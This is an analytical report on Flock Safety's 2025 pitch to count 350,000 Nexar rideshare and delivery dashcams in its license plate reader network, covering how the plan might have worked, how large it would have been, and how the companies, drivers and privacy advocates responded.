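# Flock's proposal to scan license plates from Uber and Lyft cars, and how companies, drivers and officials responded

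## The presentation and how it became public

In August 2025 Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that runs a national network of license plate cameras, wrote a presentation for the office of Georgia's attorney general. In one line, Flock counted about 350,000 dashcams in Uber, Lyft and delivery cars as part of its network. The dashcams were made by Nexar, which sells cameras to drivers and also sells data from their footage. The presentation became public on 7 August 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media published Joseph Cox's article *Flock Pitched a Plan To Turn Uber and Lyft Drivers Into Roaming Surveillance Vehicles*. Flock told Cox that it never carried out the partnership.

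### Plate readers, Flock and Nexar

An automated license plate reader, or ALPR, is a camera with software that reads the plates of passing vehicles and stores each one with a time and place, as a record called a plate read. Flock's readers also log each vehicle's color, make and model, according to the Tom's Guide article *Flock reportedly planned to co-opt Uber and Lyft vehicles*. Police can search old reads to find out where a car has been. They can also keep a hot list of wanted plates, which triggers an alert when one of them passes a reader.

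Flock's usual product is a fixed reader, mounted on a pole or building. Police and private companies were using mobile readers, which are mounted on vehicles, well before the Nexar plan (using Nexar dashcams, including those in rideshare and delivery cars, to collect plate reads for Flock). Carscoops' *Flock Reportedly Pitched Turning 350,000 Ubers And Lyfts Into License Plate Scanners* (2026) cites police patrol cars and repossession companies that send out camera cars to find vehicles.

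Garrett Langley founded Flock in 2017 with two other Georgia Tech alumni. His first concern was property crime in his Atlanta neighborhood. *What to know about Flock Safety* (Silva, 2026) reported that the company now also makes gunshot detectors, video cameras and drones. Its best-known customers are police departments and local governments, but businesses and homeowners' associations use its cameras too. Investors reportedly valued the company at $8.4 billion in April 2026. In December it announced that it would cut 28% of its workforce.

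In Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, published in August 2026, Flock gave its size as more than 120,000 cameras. Senator Hawley's letter to Langley that month, in his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), gives the same number, across 49 states, and more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month, or roughly 5,500 per camera per day. (Carscoops used the 120,000 figure for fixed readers of all makes, but Axios and Hawley both give it as the number of Flock's own cameras.) The cameras are networked, so a police department in one state can search reads from another if the agencies share them.

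Nexar sells dashcams for a few hundred dollars each, mostly to people who want a record in case of a crash, and advertises to rideshare drivers, among others. Depending on the model, the cameras film the road ahead, the cabin and the view behind, and they log the car's exact GPS position. Nexar promises "clear license plate capture" for some models. These details come from *Flock Wants to Partner With Consumer Dashcam Company*, an earlier article by Cox that 404 Media published on 27 August 2025.

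Nexar also earned money from the same cameras through its CityStream Live service, which uses AI to pick out objects such as traffic cones, turn signs and road hazards in images from customers' dashcams, and puts the pictures on an online map. Nexar blurs faces and plates on the public version. Fleet managers, companies that build self-driving cars and public agencies can pay for access to the data. On its website, Nexar said that 700,000 vehicles supply this data and that its customers drove 150 million miles a month. Both figures are useful for checking Flock's figure of 350,000.

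### How the document came out

Cox's August 2025 article was the first news of the talks between Flock and Nexar. Two anonymous sources described an integration in its early stages. Flock said by email that it was exploring a relationship with Nexar but had no product with it at the time. The article mentioned rideshare drivers only as one group of Nexar's customers and gave no number for them.

The presentation supplied the number and showed that Flock had gone beyond talking to Nexar and was pitching the idea to potential customers. Techdirt's *Flock Once Tried To Turn Every Ride Share Driver Into Part Of…* (2026) reproduced a passage in which Cox placed the pitch "right around the time" of his first article, so it is unclear whether Flock sent its cautious email before or after it wrote the presentation.

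A Georgia resident obtained the document through a public records request and shared it with 404 Media. TechSpot's *Flock wanted to put license plate cameras on 350,000 Uber and Lyft dashcams* (2026) identifies the resident as Jason Hunyar, a blogger who reports on Flock's activities in the state. The article gets other parts of the story wrong, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but the identification is consistent with what Hunyar was doing at the time. He lives in Dunwoody, an Atlanta suburb that was an early Flock customer, and he told the Atlanta station WSB-TV that he began filing open records requests late in 2025 to learn who could access data from the city's cameras. According to the records he received, more than 17 million searches had included Dunwoody's data. Houston's police accounted for 961,395 of them, and 87 agencies had searched the city's data more often than Dunwoody's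 own police.

Another of Hunyar's requests had already produced access logs showing that Flock's sales employees had opened camera feeds in Dunwoody, including one in a children's gymnastics room, to demonstrate the technology to other police departments. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reported that Flock disputed residents' description of this but confirmed that it had happened. The city council still voted unanimously to renew the contract in April 2026. Flock's confirmation matters to the later story because it shows that the records Hunyar obtained were sound on at least that occasion.

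The presentation was released through a public records request, but several writers have called it a leak. Wieland (2026) used the word in the headline *According To Leaked Pitch, Flock Cameras Were Once Nearly Put In Ubers And Lyfts*. The Next Web's *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers into a roaming surveillance network* opens with a "leaked presentation" and ends, accurately, with a "standard public records request". A leak is normally a disclosure made without permission, whereas a government office that answers a records request is following the law. The word would suit the August 2025 article better, since Cox's sources for that one had no permission to speak to the press.

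Tom's Guide calls the presentation "internal", which is also imprecise, because Flock wrote it for people outside the company. It was a pitch, so it is evidence of what Flock wanted a state office to believe about its network. It is weaker evidence of what Flock had decided to do than an internal planning memo would be, because salespeople sometimes describe a project as further along than it is.

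### Reading the line about Nexar

In a short passage, Flock wrote that "Hundreds of Commercial Business and HOA [homeowners' association] in GA [Georgia]" were part of the network. It then added the line that made the news: "Plus Nexar partnership which includes 350k Uber/Lyft and other delivery service devices." The blog FlowingData reproduced both lines from Cox's article.

Flock described the partnership in this line as a fact, without "proposed" or "planned", and used "plus" to add the dashcams to a list of things already in the network. But in the same month, Flock told Cox that it was only exploring a relationship. "Partnership" may have meant something weak, such as an agreement to keep talking. More likely, Flock presented the partnership as further along than it was, since it later said the partnership never took effect. Either way, the line is poor evidence that Nexar ever passed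 any plate reads to Flock.

The devices, by contrast, seem to have been real. Flock used the present tense ("includes"), and Nexar was already selling cameras to rideshare drivers, so Flock probably meant dashcams already on windshields, with no new equipment needed. Much of the coverage gets this wrong. TechSpot wrote of plans to "install" Flock's readers on the vehicles, The Next Web described a plan to "equip" drivers with dashcams, and Wieland's headline has Flock cameras going into the cars. The difference matters because a driver would notice a new camera on the windshield but could easily miss a change in how an existing one was used.

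The partner was Nexar, and Uber and Lyft appear in the line only as a description of where the devices were. TechSpot refers to partnerships with delivery and rideshare companies and to vehicles "operated by" them, which suggests a corporate deal that the line does not support. Drivers usually supply the car and buy the dashcam themselves, so neither company need have been involved.

TechSpot also places all 350,000 vehicles in Georgia, an understandable mistake because Flock was addressing a Georgia office and had just mentioned the state. But "in GA" refers to the businesses and homeowners' associations in the previous sentence, and the sentence about Nexar doesn't mention a location. A Georgia-only figure is also implausible. Nexar claimed 700,000 vehicles in total, so half of them would have to be in a state with about 3% of the US population. A share proportional to population would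 be about 23,000 vehicles of every kind. Atlanta may have more than its share of rideshare drivers with dashcams, but it is very unlikely to have fifteen times more.

So 350,000 is best read as a total for all of Nexar's rideshare and delivery devices, wherever they were. It is a count of devices, although 404 Media reported it as drivers and other outlets reported it as cars. The three counts are probably close but not identical, because someone who stopped driving for Lyft two years ago may still have the camera on the windshield.

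Nexar's mileage figure gives a rough check on how many of the devices were in working cars. If the 350,000 vehicles drove all of the 150 million miles a month that Nexar claimed, and its other customers drove none, each vehicle averaged about 430 miles a month, or 14 miles a day. A full-time rideshare driver can cover that in about an hour of city traffic. Unless the numbers on Nexar's website came from different years, most of the 350,000 vehicles must have belonged to people who drove for the apps only occasionally, had stopped, or did not keep the camera running. They would still have been a very large addition to a network of 120,000 cameras, but they would not all have been driving around American cities all day, as some headlines suggest.

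### Claims that go further than the evidence

Some of the later coverage made the plan sound closer to completion than anyone has shown it to be. Wieland's "nearly" is one example, and TechSpot wrote that the plan never happened "but it was close". But the two sources of August 2025 called the integration early, and in its email that month Flock had no product to offer. The Next Web's argument that the idea was far enough along to pitch to law enforcement is better supported, though a company can pitch something long before it works.

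Techdirt wrongly wrote that none of the companies, including Flock, had issued an official statement. A few paragraphs earlier, it had reported that Flock said on the record that the partnership never materialized. Uber, Lyft and Nexar did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

The most serious overstatement is The Next Web's claim that passengers "certainly would not have been told" about the data collection. The passage FlowingData quotes from Cox says only that it was unclear whether Uber, Lyft or the drivers would have been aware of it, and doesn't mention passengers. Probably nobody had planned to notify passengers, but that is a guess, and the wording of the presentation doesn't confirm it. A company wouldn't normally set out its terms of consent in a one-line item in a sales pitch, so their absence tells us little about what drivers would have had to agree to.

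## How rideshare dashcams would have fed police searches

Neither Flock nor Nexar has published a technical design for the Nexar plan, and 404 Media wrote in August 2025 that it was unclear how Flock would use the data. Nexar has explained what its cameras do with an image, and Flock has explained what police can do with a plate read, but any account of how Nexar's images would have become Flock's plate reads is inference.

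### From the windshield to a police search

Suppose an Uber driver with a Nexar dashcam passes a gray sedan parked on a side street. The camera films the sedan and logs its own GPS position. Nexar dashcams already do this on ordinary trips, without Flock. The logged position is close to the sedan's because a dashcam can only read plates at short range.

Software then has to find the plate in the image and read it. Nexar's cameras already find plates. *Driving the Future*, Nexar's post about its privacy methods, describes a neural network on the camera that detects faces, pedestrians, license plates and dashboards. The camera blurs them before it sends the image to Nexar's servers.

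The system would have had to read plates from unblurred images, because a plate reader cannot read a blurred plate. The simplest way (this is inference) would have been to add text recognition just before the blur. The camera could then send the plate number with a time and place, perhaps with a small picture of the car, and still blur the images for Nexar's map. Nexar already updates its cameras' software remotely, so drivers might not have needed new equipment, though some cameras may lack the processing power. Alternatively, the cameras could have uploaded unblurred images, and a server could have read the plates. That would have taken far more mobile data, but Flock could have used its existing recognition software.

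The transfer of plate reads from Nexar to Flock is also an inference. Nexar's customers can get its data on its own platform or through an API, which lets one company's software request data from another's, and plate reads could have been sent the same way. The evidence that Flock had access to Nexar's ordinary, blurred data is firmer. Cox (2025), in *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In*, described an internal Nexar list of organizations with access to its data. Flock's entry had "All" in the product column and "Worldwide" under location. Nexar's co-founder and chief technology officer, Bruno Fernandez-Ruiz, told Cox that this access was part of a "partnership evaluation" and covered only blurred data. Flock said that the companies had no integration. Both statements can be true, since Flock could have looked at Nexar's data without connecting it to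 its own system. Blurred images could still have been useful to Flock, because its readers also log a car's color, make and model, which a blurred plate doesn't hide. But there is no sign that Flock used the images this way.

Flock itself describes most of the remaining steps. The read of the gray sedan would go into a central cloud database, an approach that Flock pioneered, according to *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). At the time of the pitch, Flock kept reads for 30 days by default. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, cut the default to seven days, with an "Evidence Mode" that preserves particular data for active investigations.

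If the sedan is on a hot list, Flock's system alerts authorized users. *Clocking Flock*, an August 2026 article in the security trade magazine Security Management, lists the FBI's stolen-vehicle files and alerts for missing children and older people as the usual sources of wanted plates. Alerts must arrive quickly to be useful, but Nexar charges an extra $9.99 a month for a constant mobile connection, and cameras without one might have sent their reads too late to catch a moving car. Delay matters much less when searching past reads, so searching was probably the more realistic use. An officer would enter the plate and a reason for the search, and the Uber driver's sighting would appear alongside sightings from fixed readers.

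Flock's usual rules for which officers can search plate reads fit rideshare dashcams badly, because they assume that each camera has a customer who owns its data. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains that a police department can share its reads with one other department, with all departments within a certain distance or in its state, or with nobody. A department can also join National Lookup, which lets officers search for one complete plate across every department that has joined. Flock permanently records each search in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras the search covered.

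No such agency is responsible for a dashcam in an Uber. The presentation listed Nexar beside businesses and homeowners' associations, so Flock may have meant to treat it as another private customer. Private customers can't see police data, but they can let police search theirs. Under that arrangement, Nexar or Flock would have set the sharing rules for all 350,000 cameras at once, and it is unclear who outside the two companies would have checked the audit trail. Even police departments sometimes overlook choices about sharing. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management about a chief who hadn't known that his department had joined nationwide lookup.

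### What Nexar already did with its footage

CityStream Live, the service that puts blurred dashcam images on a map, already had some features of a surveillance product. Nexar's *We See Changes So You Can Act* advertises a "Virtual Camera" that lets a customer monitor any place on the map using images from passing Nexar cars. In a demonstration video that Cox described, a user picks a spot in New York City, sees the latest image and scrolls back through earlier ones. Customers could search past images by location, and plate recognition would also have let them search for where a particular car had been.

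Besides the blur, Nexar promised other protections in an FAQ about LiveMap, an earlier public map of New York City. It said it would use only a few frames from each ride and remove the start and end of every trip, so that nobody could follow a driver home. A plate-reading service would have had a reason to drop the limit on frames, since skipping frames could mean missing plates. Each read also gives the dashcam's position, so if Flock had stored an identifier for each dashcam, a series of reads would have traced a driver's whole shift.

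The limits of Nexar's protections became public in September 2025, a week after 404 Media first reported the talks between Flock and Nexar. A hacker told Cox that it took about two hours to break in and gain access to more than 130 terabytes of data, including raw dashcam recordings and GPS data. Every Nexar camera contained a digital key for uploading its own recordings, and that key also gave access to everyone else's. The hacker gave Cox a few dozen clips as proof. One shows a parent soothing a baby, and another appears to show a rideshare driver picking up passengers, whose faces are clearly visible. Nexar fixed the flaw after 404 Media contacted it. On its website in 2026, Nexar acknowledged a security incident in "early 2025", which may be this one misdated or an earlier one.

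Fernandez-Ruiz said that the recordings were customers' private backups. That would explain why they existed even though *Driving the Future* promises that Nexar removes identifying information before it sends "any data" to its cloud. The promise seems to apply only to images for products like CityStream. Nexar's *Privacy policy* (2024) makes another exception, allowing the company to train its AI on a small fraction of unblurred images, including ones that show plates. So Nexar's servers already held readable plates, and the raw recordings came with GPS data. Someone with access could have run plate recognition on the backups without changing any cameras. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened, but the blur on the camera was less of a technical barrier than Nexar's publicity suggested.

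### A rough estimate of the number of plate reads

Nexar claims to cover 150 million miles a month, which is about 214 miles for each of 700,000 vehicles. At that rate, 350,000 cars would cover 75 million miles a month. The number of plate reads depends on how many readable plates a dashcam passes per mile, which is assumed here, not measured. The last column compares the result with Flock's 20 billion scans a month.

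| Readable plates per mile | Dashcam reads per month | Compared with Flock's 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 million | 0.4% |
| 5 | 375 million | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1.5 billion | 7.5% |
| 50 | 3.75 billion | 19% |

A rate of 5 to 20 plates per mile seems plausible for a mix of city and highway driving. A forward-facing camera mostly sees the backs of cars, and on a highway it may follow the same one for miles. Georgia and some other states don't require a front plate, so oncoming traffic there would add very little. To match Flock's existing total, the dashcams would have needed to read about 267 plates per mile, or one every 20 feet, which is roughly what a driver passes on a street with an unbroken line of parked cars.

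The Nexar plan would have given Flock almost four times as many cameras but probably less than a tenth more plate reads. A fixed reader makes about 5,500 scans a day. If the average dashcam scanned 20 plates per mile, it would make about 140 scans a day, so it would take nearly 40 dashcams to match one fixed reader.

Rideshare cars probably exceed the average on both counts. A full-time driver can cover 214 miles in a day or two, and rideshare drivers spend their time in places with many plates to read, such as downtowns, airports and apartment complexes. But even if the 350,000 cars had driven every mile that Nexar claimed, the figures in the table would only double.

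Nexar's numbers are also inconsistent. *An AI Platform for the Real-World*, online in August 2025, claims more than 200 million miles a month. In a 2026 blog post, Nexar gave its whole network as 350,000 cameras and more than 100 million miles, or about 286 miles per camera. The camera count matches Flock's number, so Flock may have counted every Nexar camera as a rideshare or delivery one. The newer figures would raise the estimate by a third. Even if the 350,000 cars drove all 200 million miles, the estimate would rise less than threefold, so the number of plates per mile is still the biggest unknown.

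### Poles, patrol cars and repossession cars

The total number of reads understates what Flock stood to gain, because dashcams would have read plates in different places from fixed readers. A fixed reader photographs the cars that pass one point, day and night, but misses cars that take other roads. It also tends to miss parked cars, which can be the most revealing, since a car parked overnight usually shows where someone sleeps. Patrol cars with mobile readers can cover side streets and parking lots, but only where officers drive. Nexar says its cameras cover 98% of US highway miles, but that may not mean constant surveillance, since a road could count as covered if one dashcam passes every few hours.

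The closest precedent for the Nexar plan is Digital Recognition Network (DRN), a private company that pools plate data from cameras in the cars of repossession agents, who drive around looking for vehicles whose owners have fallen behind on payments. A private investigator once demonstrated the system to Cox by looking up a car with its owner's consent. The results showed it parked outside the owner's house, at other places around the owner's home city, and in another state during a family visit. A sister company, Vigilant Solutions, sells the same technology to the government. DRN had already shown that moving private cars could supply this kind of data. The Nexar plan would have added many more cars, with drivers who had bought their cameras to have a record in case of a crash rather than to look for plates.

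Moving readers are also harder for the public to notice. Volunteers for the DeFlock project map plate readers and have estimated that Flock has more than 100,000. Residents who find a reader on their street can ask the city council about it. A marked patrol car is recognizable as a police car, even if few people recognize the reader on it. Repossession cars are less conspicuous, and a rideshare car with a plate-reading dashcam would have looked the same as one with an ordinary dashcam.

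Dashcams would probably have made more errors than fixed readers. Flock says that only nine of every million alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate, but that figure includes only the mistakes someone notices and reports. Security consultant Jon Polly told Security Management that he was skeptical of Flock's accuracy claims. He said its cameras are closer to ordinary surveillance cameras than to specialized plate readers, depend heavily on light and weather, and struggle with fast cars. A dashcam has the same problems and also has to record through a windshield from a moving car.

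Flock could have compensated with stricter filtering, but that would have meant fewer reads than the table suggests. Flock Safety says in its plate-reader policy that it doesn't send users reads in which its software has low confidence. An officer in a patrol car can often check a read by looking at the plate. If a dashcam had read plates itself and sent only text to the server, an officer would have had no picture to check, and a misread plate would have put a stranger's car somewhere it had never been.

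### Who would have known

The camera's owner would have had the best chance of finding out about the plate scanning, but not a very good one. In September 2025 Cox spoke to three Nexar users, and none of them knew that the company was posting customers' dashcam images on a public map. That is a tiny sample, but they had missed a public product, and plate reads for police would not have been public. Nexar's explanations of consent are also unclear. Its 2026 blog post calls data sharing "opt-in", while its homepage that year says sharing blurred road images is "On by default". Fernandez-Ruiz told Cox that it depends on the jurisdiction.

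Nexar could have added plate reading to its terms without asking each customer to agree. Under its 2024 privacy policy, which was still online in June 2026, Nexar gives notice of changes it considers substantial and treats every customer as having accepted them once the notice period ends. Techdirt suspected that Flock was relying on boilerplate like this in rideshare user agreements, but it is more likely to be in Nexar's own terms, because Uber and Lyft don't run the cameras.

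Nexar's promises about police would have been harder to get around. On a help page online in the month of the pitch, Nexar wrote that it "does not voluntarily share any information" with government or law enforcement agencies. It added that its network's design would not allow government tools to use it to track and locate people. The privacy policy is looser. It allows Nexar to answer a subpoena, warrant or court order, and also to disclose personal data when the company believes in good faith that this is "appropriate" for investigating suspected illegal activity. Nexar's *Privacy Notice for Third Party Provided Services* (2025), which covers some fleets, has the same clause. A Spanish-language policy from Nexar (2025) omits that clause and mentions only legal orders and compliance with the law. The 2026 blog post is stricter still and tells customers that police need a subpoena.

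Flock is a private company, but its main customers are police, so Nexar would have had a weak argument that selling it plate reads isn't the same as sharing them with police. That argument also would not have addressed the promise about tracking. Nexar would have had trouble arguing that plate numbers aren't personal data, because it blurs plates on the grounds that they identify people. DRN makes a similar argument in its *California Automated License Plate Recognition System*, which says its stored plate data contains no personally identifying information, although police and other users can match it with registration records.

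Some drivers would not have been party to the terms. Under Nexar's *Terms and Conditions* for fleets, the company contracts with the fleet's owner, and its privacy policy leaves the fleet manager to inform drivers. The presentation counted "delivery service devices" as well as rideshare ones, so it may have included company vehicles whose drivers had never seen an agreement with Nexar.

Uber and Lyft might not have known either, since the data could have gone from the camera to Nexar and on to Flock without passing through their systems. Nexar had some links with both companies, but the companies would not have learned from those links that a dashcam was reading plates. Uber can send Nexar a driver's details, vehicle identification number and insurance information if the driver chooses, which may be one way Nexar could tell which cameras were in Uber cars. Lyft was on the hacked list of organizations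 with access to Nexar's data.

Passengers would have depended on the driver to tell them about the plate scanning. Another company, CMT, has dashcams for Uber drivers, and its *DriveScape Terms of Use* leave the driver responsible for any notice or consent that the law requires. The mapping company Bee Maps supplies a card for the car. *Dashcam Recording* tells passengers who receives the recordings and why, and says that "License plates and faces are blurred." Nexar could have supplied a similar card without the statement that plates are blurred. Plate reading would have been less intrusive for passengers than the cabin camera that some drivers already had, since it only needs the view outside.

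Passing motorists had no contract with anyone involved and no setting they could switch off. Nexar lets people request the removal of public images of a particular place if they can show a right to it, but they first have to know the images exist. The owner of the gray sedan would have had no reason to ask, since even someone standing next to the car would only have seen an Uber go by.

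## How Uber, Lyft, Nexar and drivers responded

No public statement from Uber, Lyft or Nexar about the presentation had come to light by 6 December 2026. Carscoops and The Next Web, both repeating the original article, reported in August that none of the three had answered 404 Media's requests for comment. On 25 August, 18 days after that article came out, Techdirt wrote that the companies had not offered even a "no comment", though it didn't mention contacting them itself. One of the companies may have commented on an earnings call or in its own newsroom without the press reporting it.

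The presentation also counted delivery devices, but Carscoops, The Next Web and Techdirt don't name any delivery company besides Uber or mention anyone asking another for comment.

Nexar had commented on its dealings with Flock once before, when its chief technology officer, Fernandez-Ruiz, described a "partnership evaluation". He said this 11 months before the presentation came out, so he had no reason to discuss the figure of 350,000. Nexar still hasn't said whether it supplied that figure, or whether it knew that Flock was describing a "Nexar partnership" to a state office.

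The silence of Uber and Lyft doesn't show that they knew about the plan or agreed to it. Companies often ignore questions about a deal that never happened, even when a denial would be easy and make them look good, because any comment would put their name in another round of articles. Uber also had a reason to avoid any broad promise about cameras on drivers' cars, since by then it was considering sensors of its own.

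Uber was willing to talk about other cameras. On the day of Techdirt's article, *Uber will let parents peek through a driver's selfie camera* (Holt, 2026) reported on a new feature for teenagers' trips. Uber said it would access recordings from a driver's phone only to review safety reports. That promise doesn't cover a dashcam the driver bought from another company.

### Lyft's partnership with Nexar

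Lyft had a business relationship with Nexar well before Flock's pitch. On 6 November 2024, Nexar (2024) announced in a press release that the two companies planned to combine their data to help develop self-driving cars. Nexar would contribute video and information drawn from it. Nexar said its collection held more than 45 petabytes (45 million gigabytes), with over 5 trillion images. Lyft would contribute "anonymized and aggregated" data from its marketplace. Nexar doesn't define this phrase in the release, but it probably means patterns such as where and when people request rides.

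The intended customers were companies that build self-driving cars. Jeremy Bird, an executive vice president at Lyft, said Lyft wanted to create "rideshare-specific datasets for our AV [autonomous vehicle] partners." Nexar didn't mention police, plate recognition or any plan for Lyft to put cameras in drivers' cars in the release.

It is unclear how far the partnership got. The companies announced only "plans to partner", and the release ends with a standard legal warning that statements about Lyft's partnerships involve uncertainty. The best evidence that the partnership went ahead is that Lyft was on the hacked list of organizations with access to Nexar's data. But an organization can have access without using the data much, and Flock was also on the list.

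The partnership probably does not explain how Flock could count "Uber/Lyft" devices. Nexar would have needed some way to pick out footage for its rideshare datasets, perhaps by finding the cameras in rideshare cars, but Lyft's aggregated and anonymized data would not have helped much because it doesn't identify individual cars. It also could not have identified drivers who worked only for Uber. If Nexar had a real count, it more likely came from its own customer records.

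So the partnership is not evidence that Lyft had a role in the Nexar plan, but it did give Lyft something to lose. If the plan had gone ahead, one of Lyft's data partners would have been selling plate reads from Lyft drivers' dashcams, and Lyft would have had trouble presenting itself as a bystander. Lyft would also have had some leverage, since it could have threatened to withdraw from the partnership.

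### Uber's plans for sensors on cars

Uber has its own program to collect video from the road, but it started after Flock's pitch. Awan (2026), in *Uber launches AV Labs to collect long-tail autonomous vehicle data*, reported the launch of the unit, AV Labs, on 28 January 2026. "Long-tail" refers to rare situations, which self-driving software handles badly because it has seen few examples of them. Danny Guo, Uber's vice president of engineering and science, calls the aim a "data flywheel" and argues in *Accelerating the world's autonomous future* (2026) that the hardest problem in self-driving is getting data on such situations from real roads.

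The planned fleet is small, with one car for every 700 dashcams in Flock's presentation. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*, Uber intended to put 500 of these cars on the road worldwide in 2026 to gather data for partners including Avride, Waymo and WeRide. The engineering company Roush was to fit them with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

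Uber may eventually want a network of millions of drivers, which would be several times larger than the one Flock described. JBizNews' *Uber Eyes Turning Millions Of Drivers Into Sensor Network For Self-Driving Firms* reported that Uber was exploring a plan to use its drivers' cars to collect data for companies that develop self-driving vehicles. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said at an event in San Francisco on 30 April 2026 that Uber first had to understand the sensor kits, and that every state needed clarity on "what sensors mean, and what sharing it means".

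Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* explains how the company handles this kind of video. The cameras face outward from cars that third-party operators own and drive. Uber doesn't blur faces in the training data, because software can learn from eye contact or a quick turn of the head whether a pedestrian is about to cross. It doesn't say whether it blurs license plates. But it says recordings may capture them, and it lets people ask it to delete recordings of their own plate, which would make little sense if Uber blurred every plate.

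The footage also comes with times and locations, so Uber could probably produce plate reads by running recognition software on it. But Uber says in its privacy notice that neither it nor its partners use the data to identify, track or profile people, and that its contracts forbid partners to do so. It also says it shares the recordings only with selected self-driving companies and with affiliates and contractors that process them on its behalf. Supplying Flock with plate reads from this footage would break those commitments.

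The commitments are weaker on two points. Uber says only that it keeps the recordings as long as its stated purposes or the law require, with no fixed limit. Police can also still ask for the footage. Uber says it will process all such requests under its guidelines for law enforcement. In a passage on international transfers, it says it limits government access except where the law requires it, there is an imminent threat to safety, or the person has consented.

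Uber can refuse or narrow a police request, whereas an officer with a Flock account can search for a plate without asking Flock first. The lidar and radar units on Uber's cars also tend to be easier to notice than a dashcam.

None of this is evidence that Uber had a role in the Nexar plan. AV Labs launched five months after Flock wrote the presentation, its planned fleet consists of specially equipped cars, and its customers build self-driving vehicles. But the program helps explain what Uber had at stake. Drivers and state officials who have read that Uber cars might become "roaming surveillance vehicles" may be slower to accept sensors from Uber itself. Uber also had a commercial reason to care who collected video from its drivers' cars, because Nexar sells road data to some of the same kinds of companies that AV Labs wants to supply.

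### What the platforms' rules could have stopped

Uber and Lyft allow dashcams but don't require them, according to Reyes, an installer who writes for a dashcam seller's blog. The seller has an interest in saying so, but Uber's own pages support the claim that Uber allows them. In the UK, drivers can follow Uber's *Register your dashcam* to add a camera to their account and then submit footage if a rider complains about them. Uber tells riders when a driver has registered a dashcam, and riders can cancel for free if they don't want to be recorded.

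Uber offers registration in Belgium too, and asks drivers there to enter the camera's details. In Germany, Uber tells dashcam owners that they are responsible for how they and their drivers use the camera and for any footage it records. That is reasonable when the owner decides what happens to the footage, but it would have been much less so under the Nexar plan, in which Nexar could have changed what the camera did through a software update.

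These rules are mostly about the people inside the car, and so is Uber's training module with RAINN, an American organization against sexual violence. RAINN's *Appropriate Behavior in a Shared Space* tells people not to film others without their consent, and warns that local rules may require drivers with dashcams to inform riders and get their consent. A driver could have followed all of these rules while using a camera that read the plates of passing cars, since a driver can tell riders about a dashcam without saying what its software does with footage of the road.

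The closest thing to a rule against the Nexar plan is advice from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Best Practices for Rideshare Drivers Using Dashcams*, which Uber agreed to give drivers in its app and on its website. The advice is to share video with third parties only for reasons that "align with the original reason for recording". Helping police search for strangers' cars is a different purpose from keeping a record of a crash.

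But this recommendation is for drivers, and Nexar would have sent the data. The Future of Privacy Forum also advises drivers to read a dashcam's terms carefully to see where the data goes. Reading them would have been of limited use here, because Nexar's statements about sharing data with police are inconsistent.

The same guidance warns that many rideshare companies have policies against "widely disseminating recordings". Such a policy would clearly apply to a driver who posts a video of a passenger online, but it's less clear that it would apply to plate reads. Nexar could have argued that a plate number with a time and place isn't a recording, and that sending it to one company isn't wide dissemination. The second argument would have been weak if police departments across the country could search the reads.

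Uber or Lyft could have written a new rule banning dashcams from sending plate reads to anyone. The obvious penalty would have been cutting off a driver's access to the app. In a policy published by Colorado's labor department, Uber (2025) acknowledges that losing access "even temporarily, can be disruptive". The rule would have been difficult to enforce because Uber could use a registration system like the Belgian one to learn which drivers have a Nexar camera, but not what the camera's software was doing. The penalty would also have fallen on drivers who might not have known about the plate reading.

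Pressure on Nexar would probably have worked better. Lyft had a data partnership with Nexar, and Uber had an arrangement to send it drivers' details at their request. Either company could have made its arrangement conditional on Nexar promising not to supply plate reads to Flock, but only if it had learned of the plan in time. It is unclear whether either did.

The platforms' rules on police requests apply only to data that the platforms hold, so they would not have covered plate reads that never passed through the platforms' systems. The plan might have given police a way around those rules. An officer who wants to know where an Uber driver went during a shift would normally have to ask Uber or get the information from the driver's phone. Plate reads that identified the dashcam could have revealed much of the same route.

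### Drivers

The public record contains very little from drivers. Carscoops, Techdirt, The Next Web and Tom's Guide discussed what the plan would have meant for drivers, but none quoted a driver or a driver organization. Cox interviewed three Nexar users in September 2025, but they were talking about Nexar's public map, not this plan.

No organized driver position for or against the plan had come to light by 6 December 2026, but that doesn't show that drivers didn't care. Groups such as Rideshare Drivers United in California, and the Independent Drivers Guild and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance in New York, may have raised the plan with their members without any of these outlets reporting it. It may also have come up on The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, or in online forums, though a few forum comments would not amount to an organized position.

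Writers speaking on drivers' behalf have usually described the plan in strong terms. In a passage quoted by FlowingData, Cox called it a plan to "conscript" drivers. Techdirt called it "hijacking" and described the drivers as "underpaid gig workers". These are the writers' own judgments, and they would fit better if drivers were kept uninformed than if they were asked for consent or paid. It is unclear from the presentation which would have happened.

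Flock's proposal could have put drivers at risk. Tom's Guide reported that some opponents of Flock have cut down its poles, and suggested that moving cameras would protect the company's equipment from such attacks. But that equipment would have been inside drivers' own cars. People angry at Flock could not have told which dashcams were reading plates, so drivers with ordinary ones might have been at risk too.

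Drivers who objected would also have had a reason to keep their Nexar cameras running. Dashcam footage may be a driver's only evidence against a false complaint, so it can protect their income as well as their car. Drivers who unplugged the camera would have had to give up that evidence or buy another brand.

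## How privacy advocates and officials responded

Very few people outside the companies responded publicly to the Nexar plan itself. The known objections came from the blog Techdirt, a campaign site, a petition to Congress and a few news writers. Civil liberties groups, Georgia lawmakers and members of Congress said a great deal about Flock in August and September 2026, but about its existing cameras and the police officers who had misused them.

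### Objections to the Nexar plan

The earliest objections date from August 2025, when only the talks between Flock and Nexar were public. A day after 404 Media's first article, the campaign site Ban the Cams warned that a partnership could turn private cars into a mobile data collection network for police. On 31 August, Coleman (2025), in the letter *Demand for Legislative Oversight*, asked Congress to stop the Department of Homeland Security and police from using private dashcam data without the "explicit, informed consent" of vehicle owners. Coleman also asked for disclosure of any such partnership and independent audits of how the data was used. By March 2026, 4,088 people had signed the letter.

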